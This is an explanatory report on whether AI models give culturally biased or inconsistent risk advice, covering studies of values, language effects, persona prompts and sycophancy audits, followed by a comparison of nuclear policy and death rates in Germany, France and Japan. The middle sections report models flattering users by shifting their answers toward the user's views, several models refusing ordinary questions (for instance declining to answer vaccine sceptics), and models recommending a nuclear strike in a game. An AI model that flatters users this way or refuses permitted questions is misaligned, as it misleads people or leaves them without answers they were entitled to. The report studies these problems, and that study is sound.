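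Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, GPT's answers resembled people's less the further their culture was from American culture (a correlation of −0.70). GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

"American" may be too narrow a description of this result. GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly (0.85) with the nation's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, so the model may resemble people in rich, educated and well-connected societies. On some dimensions of the survey, it did not closely resemble any nation. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that Atari's team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions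 in Spanish, and that the results hardly changed.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether American companies had passed on their own values to their models by comparing ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American ones. Each model completed a questionnaire about moral principles and rated how justifiable it found 19 acts, including divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty. All twenty answered more like American than Chinese participants. On the 19 acts, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers only about a tenth less than the American models did, and asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity also made little difference.

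A few topics accounted for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from one principle, Care, which concerns avoiding physical and emotional harm to others. The Americans and the models rated it very highly, while the Chinese participants gave it average ratings.

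Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models, and developers everywhere train assistants to be harmless. The researchers can't tell how much each contributes, because companies disclose too little about their training. Harmlessness training might also explain the results of the questionnaires about risky activities, since it could make a model seem American on a test of morality and overcautious on a test of health risks. None of these studies tested that connection.

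*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) seems to contradict the Chinese result. For that study, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe politically important people in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed how favourable the descriptions were. The journal version, published in 2026, covers 19 models and 3,991 people, according to Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). Western models tended to describe people associated with human rights and inclusion more favourably. Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with state stability and economic control, and less favourable ones of Chinese dissidents. Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned towards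 conservative nationalism.

Both results can be true, because developers may concentrate on subjects that are politically sensitive for them and leave other moral questions to training text and methods that the whole industry shares. An assistant's default stance would then depend more on who built it for hazards that are often political, such as nuclear power, than for questions such as how long to keep cooked rice.

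A model can also misjudge what people in different countries value. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how an average person in each of 48 nations would answer a moral questionnaire, and compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people. Their study, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, found that the models overestimated some values, especially Care, and underestimated others, especially Purity, which concerns sanctity and avoiding degradation. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The participants answered online and may have been more educated than others in their countries, although the researchers adjusted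 for age and sex.

This finding concerns the models' knowledge of other people, though press coverage sometimes presents it as more evidence that AI has Western values. It is a practical problem for the policy of following local norms, because an assistant can't follow norms that it gets wrong. Its default answers also least resemble the values of the people it would misjudge most.

### Models, publics and experts on climate change

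Climate research addresses hazards more directly, because it compares AI models' answers about a real danger with the views of publics and experts.

*AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models, including GPT-4o, Grok-2 and several small open ones, with the public in 72 countries, using questions from a United Nations climate survey of more than 73,000 people. Most models expressed more concern than the average person in most countries about climate change's effects on daily life and about long-term commitments. On measures that governments are taking now, most models were closer to public opinion. The models also differed from one another, and Llama 3.1 expressed less concern about effects on daily life than the public in most countries.

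The models did not closely match any country or group of countries, including Western ones, although many studies of values find that models resemble Western publics. Locatelli and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance between a model and its nearest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between pairs of similar countries.

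The method probably accounts for some of this distance. The researchers looked at the probability a model gave to each answer, and earlier work had found that models tend to put nearly all of it on one answer, while a public is usually divided. If 70 per cent of a country answers "yes" to a question and 30 per cent "no", the distance between the country and a model that always answers "yes" is about 0.41, even though the model agrees with the majority. The same tendency can push a model's average answer towards the end of a scale, so it might also explain some of the extra concern.

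If the public underestimated the danger of climate change, it would be an improvement for assistants to show more concern than the public does. Checking this requires a comparison with experts. *Climate in the Machine*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, compared GPT models' answers with expert ratings in the 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The models systematically overestimated the effects of climate change, especially when told to answer as a climate scientist. The thesis also found a model that did not, so the error is avoidable.

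Judged against expert consensus, this is a mistake in estimating climate risk, regardless of how much of that risk one finds acceptable. It also suggests that an assistant's default stance doesn't necessarily match expert opinion, even on a subject about which experts have published thousands of pages.

Models do not express alarm about every large danger. In *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 expressed much more optimism than people did about the creation of human-level AI. Calling a model "cautious" is therefore of little use without saying what it is cautious about.

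### From a test to advice about a real hazard

A model's choices between gambles may not be a good guide to its advice about rare dangers, because people often disagree more about how likely these dangers are than about how much risk to accept. For a person who has 400 and faces a 1 per cent chance of being left with 100, full insurance is worth 3 with no risk aversion (*r* = 0) and about 5.50 with substantial risk aversion (*r* = 1). If the chance of the loss were 2 per cent, insurance would be worth 6 even at *r* = 0, so doubling the estimate has a slightly larger effect than raising *r* from 0 to 1. The two neighbours in the first section disagreed about the chance of a reactor accident by a factor of 100, which would outweigh most differences in attitude.

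Constant relative risk aversion also fails where the stakes are highest. At *r* = 1 or above, any chance of ending up with nothing, however small, makes a gamble worse than every sure amount. If ending up with nothing stood for death, a person with that attitude would never cross a road. So we can't infer much from even an accurate *r* for money about how a model will weigh a tiny risk of dying. People also treat the two kinds of risk differently. The Chinese students who were bolder than Americans with investments were no bolder with medical decisions.

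Similar values are a still weaker guide to a model's attitude to risk. Worldviews explain little of what individual people fear, and Americans who share most of their values disagree about nuclear power. Even if a model answers questions about divorce and corporal punishment exactly like an average American, its estimate of the danger from a reactor could come from an engineering textbook, a campaign leaflet or a film.

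The format of these tests is another reason for caution. Most require a single number or letter, while a real user gets several paragraphs and may be asked where they live. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments did not hold up. Their criticism doesn't apply equally to every study here, but a preference that depends on an option's label is unlikely to persist in a conversation.

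*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a related problem in moral advice. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that, when given moral dilemmas, the models consistently favoured doing nothing and said "no" more often than "yes". If the bias towards "no" also affected advice about hazards, an assistant might answer "no" both to a resident who asked "Should I move away from the plant?" and to a neighbour who asked "Is it all right to stay?", giving them opposite advice.

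A better test would ask an assistant such questions in ordinary language and in several wordings, and let it answer at length. Researchers could then separately record its estimate of how likely an accident is, its judgment of whether that risk is acceptable, and its advice to the person.

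## Does the advice change with the user's language or identity?

Two people who ask an assistant the same question about a hazard can get different answers for three reasons. They may write in different languages. One of them, or a company whose product uses the model, may have added a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given country, profession or group. Or the assistant may infer something about the user from the conversation, such as how they vote, and adjust its answer without being asked.

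Some of this variation is deliberate adaptation, which is desirable. Advice about the yellow fever vaccine, for example, should differ between the Amazon and Norway. In accommodation, the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's apparent beliefs. It might give a gloomier account of vaccine side effects to someone who has been complaining about vaccines. Answers can also change through error, perhaps because the model is less accurate about medicine in Turkish than in English. Users can't easily tell which of these has happened, because each user normally sees only one answer.

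### The language of the question

Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, put 426 questions about diseases to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts, such as the direct answer, the supporting evidence and the caveats for individual patients, and to judge whether each part agreed with the English version. The direct answers agreed most often. Depending on the model and language, 15 to 38 per cent of them were inconsistent with the English, compared with 60 to 86 per cent of the caveats.

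These figures make the answers look more contradictory than they were, because missing parts also counted as inconsistencies, and Turkish answers often left parts out. But omissions can matter too, such as when two answers recommend the same treatment and only one explains who should avoid it.

Chatbots' answers also vary within a single language, so a comparison between languages needs a baseline. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) describes one way to get it, in which researchers asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each in the original wording and in five rephrased forms. The answers were highly consistent overall, though less so for some phrasings. Schlicht and colleagues used their models' least random setting but did not measure the variation that remained.

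They also measured consistency, not accuracy, so their results can't show which language got the better answer. Where researchers have checked accuracy, chatbots have usually been more accurate in English. This was true in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, and nearly all the chatbots in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* scored higher in English than in German. However, the websites a user might consult instead may also be worse in other languages. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* reports that Romanian websites about autism were less complete than English ones. It also reports that chatbots gave more accurate answers than the websites when researchers asked about one item at a time, particularly in Romanian.

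A model makes a different kind of error when it treats the user's language as a sign of where they live. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 questions about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 75 per cent of the answers to English questions assumed American rules and 53 per cent of the answers to Chinese questions assumed China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or answered in general terms, but the pattern was the same, and it held for every model, American or Chinese.

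This matters for risk because vaccination schedules and evacuation plans also differ by country. A user's language is a poor guide to which ones apply. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), only 61 per cent of conversations were in English, and the rest were in 64 other languages. A Mandarin speaker in Sydney who asks when to vaccinate a baby needs the Australian schedule. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the user's location, or at least start by saying which country its answer assumes.

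The language of a prompt can change a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed country in a two-country strategy game. The opponent could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt contained nothing about civilians or ethics. When the country was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, it did so in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese runs. When the country would otherwise lose, the rates were 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

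A faulty translation could produce such a gap, so Touchent also varied the language the model had to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the language of the reasoning. The Japanese reasoning often included the harm a strike would do to people, which the prompt had left out. Because the rules of the game fixed the odds, the change appears to be in the risk evaluation, not the risk estimate.

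The result doesn't support a general rule that models are more careful in Japanese, or in any language other than English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English when its country was winning, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. A board game about nuclear weapons is also very different from advice about a power station. Still, the result gives researchers a good reason to check whether Japanese text about Hiroshima affects what assistants tell Japanese users about reactors.

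The usual explanation for such effects is that a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the Aegean islands dispute, where Turkish documents more often support Turkey and Greek ones more often support Greece. Safety filters can also differ by language. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), three models refused to discuss the ethics of genetically modifying humans when the researchers asked in Norwegian.

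### Persona prompts

If a developer wanted an assistant to follow local norms, the easiest method would be to tell it to answer as a local person. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for risk attitude. They used surveys in which people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had chosen between lotteries. For each participant, they told GPT-4o and o1-mini to play a person of the same city, age, gender, education and income, and to choose between the same lotteries. They then estimated *r*, the measure of risk aversion from the previous section, for the real and the simulated people.

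| City | Real people | GPT-4o, English prompt | GPT-4o, Chinese prompt | o1-mini, English prompt | o1-mini, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The simulated people were more risk-averse than the real ones in every case except o1-mini's simulation of Hong Kong, and the errors were large. For example, one of the Sydney lotteries offered an even chance of 0.50 or 20, an average of 10.25. Someone with the real participants' *r* of 0.42 would value that gamble as much as a sure 7.33, while someone with GPT-4o's simulated *r* of 1.39 would value it at about 1.71.

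In all four comparisons, the models' simulations matched the participants less closely when the prompts were in Chinese, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mainly from English and miss cues in Chinese. But three of the four differences are small, and most of the evidence for a language effect comes from GPT-4o's simulation of Nanjing, where *r* was 0.36 with Chinese prompts and 0.95 with English prompts.

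GPT-4o ranked the four cities correctly, from Hong Kong as the most cautious to Nanjing as the least, but this does not establish that its answers drew on information about local attitudes. The surveys used different lotteries, and those differences alone could have produced the same order. Running the same simulations without the city names would have shown whether they did. The samples also represent whole cities poorly. In Dhaka, for example, all the respondents were male and most were taxi drivers.

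Both models are now old, and newer ones may play these roles better. Still, the simulated attitudes had a similar bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the real participants' distributions varied much more in shape. A persona prompt of this kind seems to produce the model's general idea of a careful person, whichever city the prompt names.

### What the assistant infers about the user

Researchers usually call accommodation "sycophancy" and trace it to training in which human raters reward answers that agree with them. It is hard to measure. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) gave three models 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism in six languages, and asked for the models' own stance on each. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45 per cent of the opinions in Arabic, 18 per cent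 in English and 10 per cent in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43 per cent in French and 2 per cent in Portuguese.

These big differences may come from the models' own stances on abortion changing between languages, rather than from accommodation. Either could change how many opinions a model agreed with, and the prompts attributed each opinion to "one of my friends", so the models had no clear sign of what the user believed.

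A better test records the model's own answer first and then adds an opposing opinion. Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, did this with 436 yes-or-no questions in Japanese, English, Spanish and French. Overall, ChatGPT moved towards the user's opinion much more than Gemini did, though it moved least in Japanese. When asked whether warehouses should put safety before speed, both models at first answered "yes" every time in all four languages. When the user disagreed, ChatGPT kept its answer in English and Japanese but nearly always changed it in Spanish and French, while Gemini kept its answer only in English. How readily a model gives in to the user can therefore depend on the language, and a developer who tests only in English may miss the problem. However, the study used small models from 2024, and its forced one-word answers left no room for partial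 concessions.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the most thorough study of current assistants. It used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems on five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. In most of them, a fictional user revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts for each topic were essentially identical apart from the view, so differences in the answers users received must come from the view or from chance. Fifty repetitions of each combination keep the effect of chance small.

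Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 10 means it should be legal in all cases, and on climate change, 10 means full agreement with the scientific consensus. An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal. The table compares users at the two ends of the range.

| System | Abortion: share of answers taking a position (strongly liberal / strongly conservative user) | Abortion: average position (same users) | Climate: average position (user strongly accepts / strongly doubts the science) |
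|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% / 76% | 8.4 / 4.8 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% / 35% | few answers | 9.9 / 9.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% / 14% | 4.1 / 0.1 | 8.4 / 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% / 16% | 8.2 / 0.1 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% / 9% | 8.4 / 6.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% / 0% | none | 10.0 / 9.5 |

On climate change, four systems gave believers and doubters nearly the same answers. Gemma's answers also followed the science, but only about half of those it gave doubters took a position. Only Grok substantially changed its account of the facts. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to doubters sided with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. When the user had revealed nothing, Grok's first answers averaged 9.6.

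The systems responded very differently to questions about abortion. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and leaned towards each user's side. Gemma refused everyone. DeepSeek usually refused, but it told the few strongly conservative users it answered almost the opposite of what it told liberals. Claude rarely took a position except with strongly conservative users, and even then it didn't reliably agree with them. An assistant can therefore treat users unequally just by choosing whom to answer.

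An average score would hide most of this. Timoneda also had conversations with an earlier version, Grok 3, which gave strongly liberal users an average of 9.2 on abortion when it took a position, compared with 4.4 for Grok 4.3. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages are 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3.

Timoneda explains the contrast between topics by the drawbacks of each kind of answer for the developer. On abortion, people can quote a plain answer as the company's opinion, an agreeable answer looks manipulative if users compare answers, and a refusal is unhelpful. Companies weigh these drawbacks differently, so their systems behave differently. On climate change, a company can defend giving everyone the same firm answer because the evidence supports it. Nobody minds flattery about pizza, and all six systems moved towards the user's taste, so they are able to adapt their answers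 even on topics where they hold back.

This is plausible, but the experiment measured the models' behaviour, not the companies' reasons. Training data could explain part of the result more simply. Reliable sources mostly agree on the causes of climate change, so a model may have learned a firm answer before any developer considered the political consequences. Text about abortion includes well-argued cases for both sides, so a hint about the user could easily change which side the model favours.

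Both explanations lead to similar predictions about hazards that mix settled facts with contested values. Assistants would give fairly consistent answers about how many people a type of reactor accident has killed, but their answers would vary more on whether a country ought to build reactors. A question like "Is nuclear power safe?" involves both issues. An assistant that treats the whole question as contested may distort or withhold facts it would otherwise state plainly, while one that treats it all as settled may present a value judgment as fact.

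Timoneda's additional test on vaccine safety suggests that the first danger is real. GPT-5.5, Claude and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to every user who had stated a view, and DeepSeek's answers varied slightly. But Gemma refused to take a position in 47 per cent of its answers to strong sceptics, who have the most to gain from a clear answer. Grok's answers averaged 5.2 for strong sceptics and 3.7 for moderate ones, on a scale where 10 means that vaccines are safe and effective. A single model scored this part of the study, so small differences deserve little weight, but the differences for Gemma and Grok are not small.

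A system's behaviour on abortion may not predict its behaviour on nuclear power. DeepSeek refused about three quarters of the abortion questions but answered most of those about Catalan independence, where its average ranged from 1.7 for strong unionists to 9.8 for strong supporters of independence. The study also used one language and assigned users political views, not nationalities. Nationality may matter too, as it did in the experiments on personal dilemmas mentioned in the first section.

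### Telling adaptation, accommodation and error apart

Nobody appears to have published an audit that puts the same questions about nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines to current assistants in several languages. The closest studies each cover part of this. *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) compared vaccination information across languages, but used a version of ChatGPT that is now two years old. The newer vaccine benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge rather than advice. Timoneda's vaccine conversations vary the user's opinion but not the language.

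The missing audit would have to vary language, location and opinion separately. For example, researchers could write a question about a hazard in two languages, place the user in one of two countries, and make the user worried about the hazard, dismissive of it or silent about their views. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions. Repeating each version 30 times to measure random variation would take 360 conversations per assistant for one question. The researchers would then score the estimate, the account of local conditions, the evaluation and the final advice separately.

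If the answer changes with the stated country, in the same way in both languages, and the change matches real differences between the two places, the change is adaptation. If the answer changes with the language while the country and the user's opinion stay the same, the change is almost certainly an error, and both versions have to be checked against the evidence to find out which is wrong. If the risk estimate rises for worried users and falls for dismissive ones, the change is accommodation, because a user's opinion doesn't affect how dangerous a reactor is.

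The evaluation is harder to classify, because a user's values can be a good reason to change the advice. Anna and Ben should get different advice about living near the reactor because they would save different amounts of rent, and values can matter in the same way. So when an assistant gives a worried user more cautious advice, it may be flattering them or taking their priorities into account. One way to separate the two is to compare a user who gives a reason ("I would pay a lot to avoid even a small risk") with one who only states a conclusion ("nuclear power is a disaster"). The first has told the assistant something relevant to the decision. If the second gets the same change in advice, the assistant is more likely to be flattering them. Whether advice should follow the values of a whole society is a separate question.

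The wording of the test also affects the results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) shows that a model's measured lean on climate change can differ severalfold depending on whether researchers fill in a template or have a language model write the prompts. Short tests may also miss much of a model's sycophancy. Timoneda cites a study in which arguing with the model over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking a direct question.

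Even a perfect audit couldn't show whether an adaptation was deliberate, since a written rule and an unintended effect of training might produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know what the developer intended. Under OpenAI's published rules, the accident rate an assistant reports should not depend on who asks. But Timoneda found that neither those rules nor Anthropic's public statement on political even-handedness explains how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

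## What should an assistant say about nuclear power in Germany, France and Japan?

Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. France intends to build at least six new ones. Japan, the only one of the three to have had a major accident, is restarting old reactors and plans to replace them. Researchers in all three countries read the same studies of radiation, so an assistant advising people there needs to know how much of the countries' disagreement is about danger.

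### How the three countries got here

France and Japan both turned to nuclear power because they had little oil or gas. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government ordered dozens of reactors with little public debate, and nuclear power now supplies about two thirds of the country's electricity. When fallout from Chernobyl reached France in 1986, officials played it down, which damaged trust in them but not the programme. Germany had plenty of coal and a protest movement that had fought reactor projects since the 1970s. The same fallout led German parents to keep children out of sandpits, and it strengthened the Greens, who joined the government that passed the first phase-out law in 2002.

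A later German government extended the plants' operating lives in September 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government shut the eight oldest reactors and decided to close the rest by the end of 2022. In *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP*, Haunss and Blessing (2024) attribute this reversal to the public debate of those months. Unlike supporters of longer operation, supporters of an exit quickly settled on demands that other politicians could adopt. German reactors faced no tsunamis, so the accident revealed little about their particular weaknesses. But it showed that a rich country with experienced engineers could lose control of a reactor, which is a fair reason to raise a risk estimate.

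Germany is still dismantling its nuclear plants, and operators can pay for the work over the next three financial years (Bundestag, *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt*, 2026). But the debate over nuclear power has reopened. Former plant managers say a restart is technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026), and the expert council of the think tank R21 wants a larger role for nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie*, 2026). Specialists in the economics ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026).

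France plans to build six reactors of a new type, the EPR2, at three existing sites, with an option for eight more. In August 2026 the government authorised preparatory work at the second site (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). Deye reported in October that the final investment decision was due by the end of the year (*EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, 2026).

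Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. A restart at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2026 brought the number of restarted reactors to 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20 per cent of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from 9.4 per cent in fiscal 2024, according to Japan Herald's *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand*. *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (Ohno, 2026) describes plans to replace two to five reactors in the 2040s and 11 to 14 in the 2050s.

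### What the public thinks

Public opinion on nuclear power differs less between Germany, France and Japan than policy does. GlobeScan (2011) polled 23 countries for the BBC a few months after Fukushima and compared the answers with a 2005 poll.

| Country | Against building new reactors, 2005 | Against building new reactors, 2011 | Wanted all reactors closed, 2005 | Wanted all reactors closed, 2011 |
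|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 73% | 90% | 26% | 52% |
| France | 66% | 83% | 16% | 25% |
| Japan | 76% | 84% | 15% | 27% |

In 2011, more than four in five people in France opposed new reactors, nearly as many as in Germany. The countries differed more over the reactors they already had. Japan also differed from the other two on the alternatives. In Germany, 62 per cent agreed that efficiency, sun and wind could almost entirely replace coal and nuclear power within 20 years, as did 67 per cent in France. In Japan, 59 per cent disagreed, the only majority to do so among the 23 countries surveyed. Someone who expects imported gas to replace a reactor has a reason to keep the reactor that is unrelated to its accident rate.

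Opinion has since moved towards nuclear power. In April 2023, as the last German plants closed, 59 per cent of respondents to the broadcaster ARD's DeutschlandTrend poll called the exit wrong and 34 per cent called it right. A 2025 Innofact survey for the price-comparison site Verivox found 55 per cent in favour of returning to nuclear power. In France, about two thirds supported new reactors in a 2022 Ifop poll. In Japan, 51 per cent supported restarts in an Asahi Shimbun poll of February 2023, the first majority in that newspaper's polls since the accident. The polls asked different questions, so the results can't be used to rank the countries, but in both German polls a majority disagreed with their country's policy.

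To find out what lies behind such opinions, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched an online questionnaire in November 2022. Gilli, Bull and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,008 replies in *The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy*. Because the questionnaire circulated mainly through nuclear networks, 61 per cent of respondents had worked in the industry, so the totals cannot be used to measure public opinion, but the differences between countries are still interesting. Even in this sample, 50 per cent of Germans opposed new plants and 39 per cent supported them, while majorities in every other country with more than 100 replies were in favour.

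Respondents' reasons also differed by country. Asked for the strongest argument against nuclear power, 51 per cent of the Japanese chose the risk of an accident, while the French and Germans most often chose radioactive waste. For the strongest argument in favour, most of the French and Germans chose low greenhouse gas emissions, while the Japanese most often chose energy independence.

### How many people does it kill?

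The usual way to compare energy sources is to divide the deaths they cause by the electricity they produce. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, from the research publisher Our World in Data, gives these figures per terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
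| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal and gas figures come from *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), and nearly all of those deaths are from air pollution in Europe. The wind and solar figures come from accident records that Sovacool and colleagues compiled in 2016. For nuclear power, Ritchie divides the deaths from two accidents, 433 for Chernobyl and 2,314 for Fukushima, by the 96,876 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity the world produced from 1965 to 2021. This leaves out accidents in uranium mines and other routine harm. Markandya and Wilkinson include such harm and estimate about 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power. The gaps between nuclear, wind and solar power are too small to mean much.

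All but one of the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation and its aftermath. Many of those who died were elderly people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes. The Japanese government has attributed the remaining death, a worker's lung cancer, to radiation.

Chernobyl's toll is much harder to establish. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. Ritchie's figure adds later deaths among the most heavily exposed workers and a high estimate of deaths from thyroid cancer, which many children developed after drinking contaminated milk, but it includes no other cancers. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, estimated in 2005 that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization included people in less contaminated districts and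 estimated up to 9,000 deaths. Cardis and colleagues (2006) included the rest of Europe and projected 16,000 cancer deaths by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned, covered the whole world and estimated 30,000 to 60,000.

These estimates differ mainly in how many lightly exposed people they include. They all rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose of radiation, however small the dose:

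expected deaths = average dose × number of people × risk per unit of dose

Regulators commonly assume that a person's risk of dying of cancer rises by about 5 percentage points per sievert, the unit of radiation dose, and proportionally less for smaller doses. If 500 million Europeans each received an extra 0.0005 sieverts, which is what people absorb from natural sources in two to three months, each person's risk would rise by 1 in 40,000. That implies 0.0005 × 500,000,000 × 0.05 = 12,500 deaths. No study could confirm this figure, because around 100 million of those people will die of cancer anyway. If doses this small are harmless, the extra radiation would cause no deaths.

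Evidence, mostly from survivors of the atomic bombs, clearly shows harm above about 0.1 sieverts. Below that level, supporters of the model can point to Richardson and colleagues' (2023) study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, which found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even among workers who had received a total of less than 0.1 sieverts. Critics reply that cells repair small amounts of damage, and that lifestyle differences could produce such small effects. The French academies of science and medicine rejected the model for low doses in a 2005 report, while the American National Academies endorsed it a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the model.

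Someone can accept the model as a cautious basis for safety limits and still distrust it for estimating deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends the model for setting limits but advises against estimating deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations.

For an assistant, the important question is how much the dispute changes the comparison with other energy sources. Replacing Ritchie's 433 with each of the other estimates gives the following results:

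| Deaths assumed for Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 9,000 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |

Even the last figure is less than a quarter of the figure for gas and a small fraction of that for coal. Only one outlying estimate changes the ranking. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and colleagues attributed 985,000 deaths to Chernobyl, which would put nuclear power at about 10, between gas and coal. Reviewers criticised the book for blaming radiation for deaths that had many other causes in the collapsing Soviet Union. An assistant can therefore tell users in all three countries that nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal or gas, as long as it also explains why the exact number is uncertain.

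### What the numbers leave open

A large reactor produces about 10 terawatt-hours a year. At the rates in the first table, a coal plant with the same output would kill about 246 people a year and the reactor 0.3, though the reactor's deaths would be concentrated in very rare disasters. Choosing coal to rule out such a disaster would mean accepting about 800 times as many deaths on average, or nearly 40 times as many with the highest Chernobyl estimate in the table. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that coal and gas replaced much of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phase-out and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

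Death rates and carbon emissions don't help someone choose between a reactor and a wind farm, because both are very safe and have similarly low emissions. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put lifetime emissions at about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power and 11 for onshore wind, compared with 820 for coal. The choice depends on what supplies electricity when the wind isn't blowing, and on costs and burdens that death rates don't measure.

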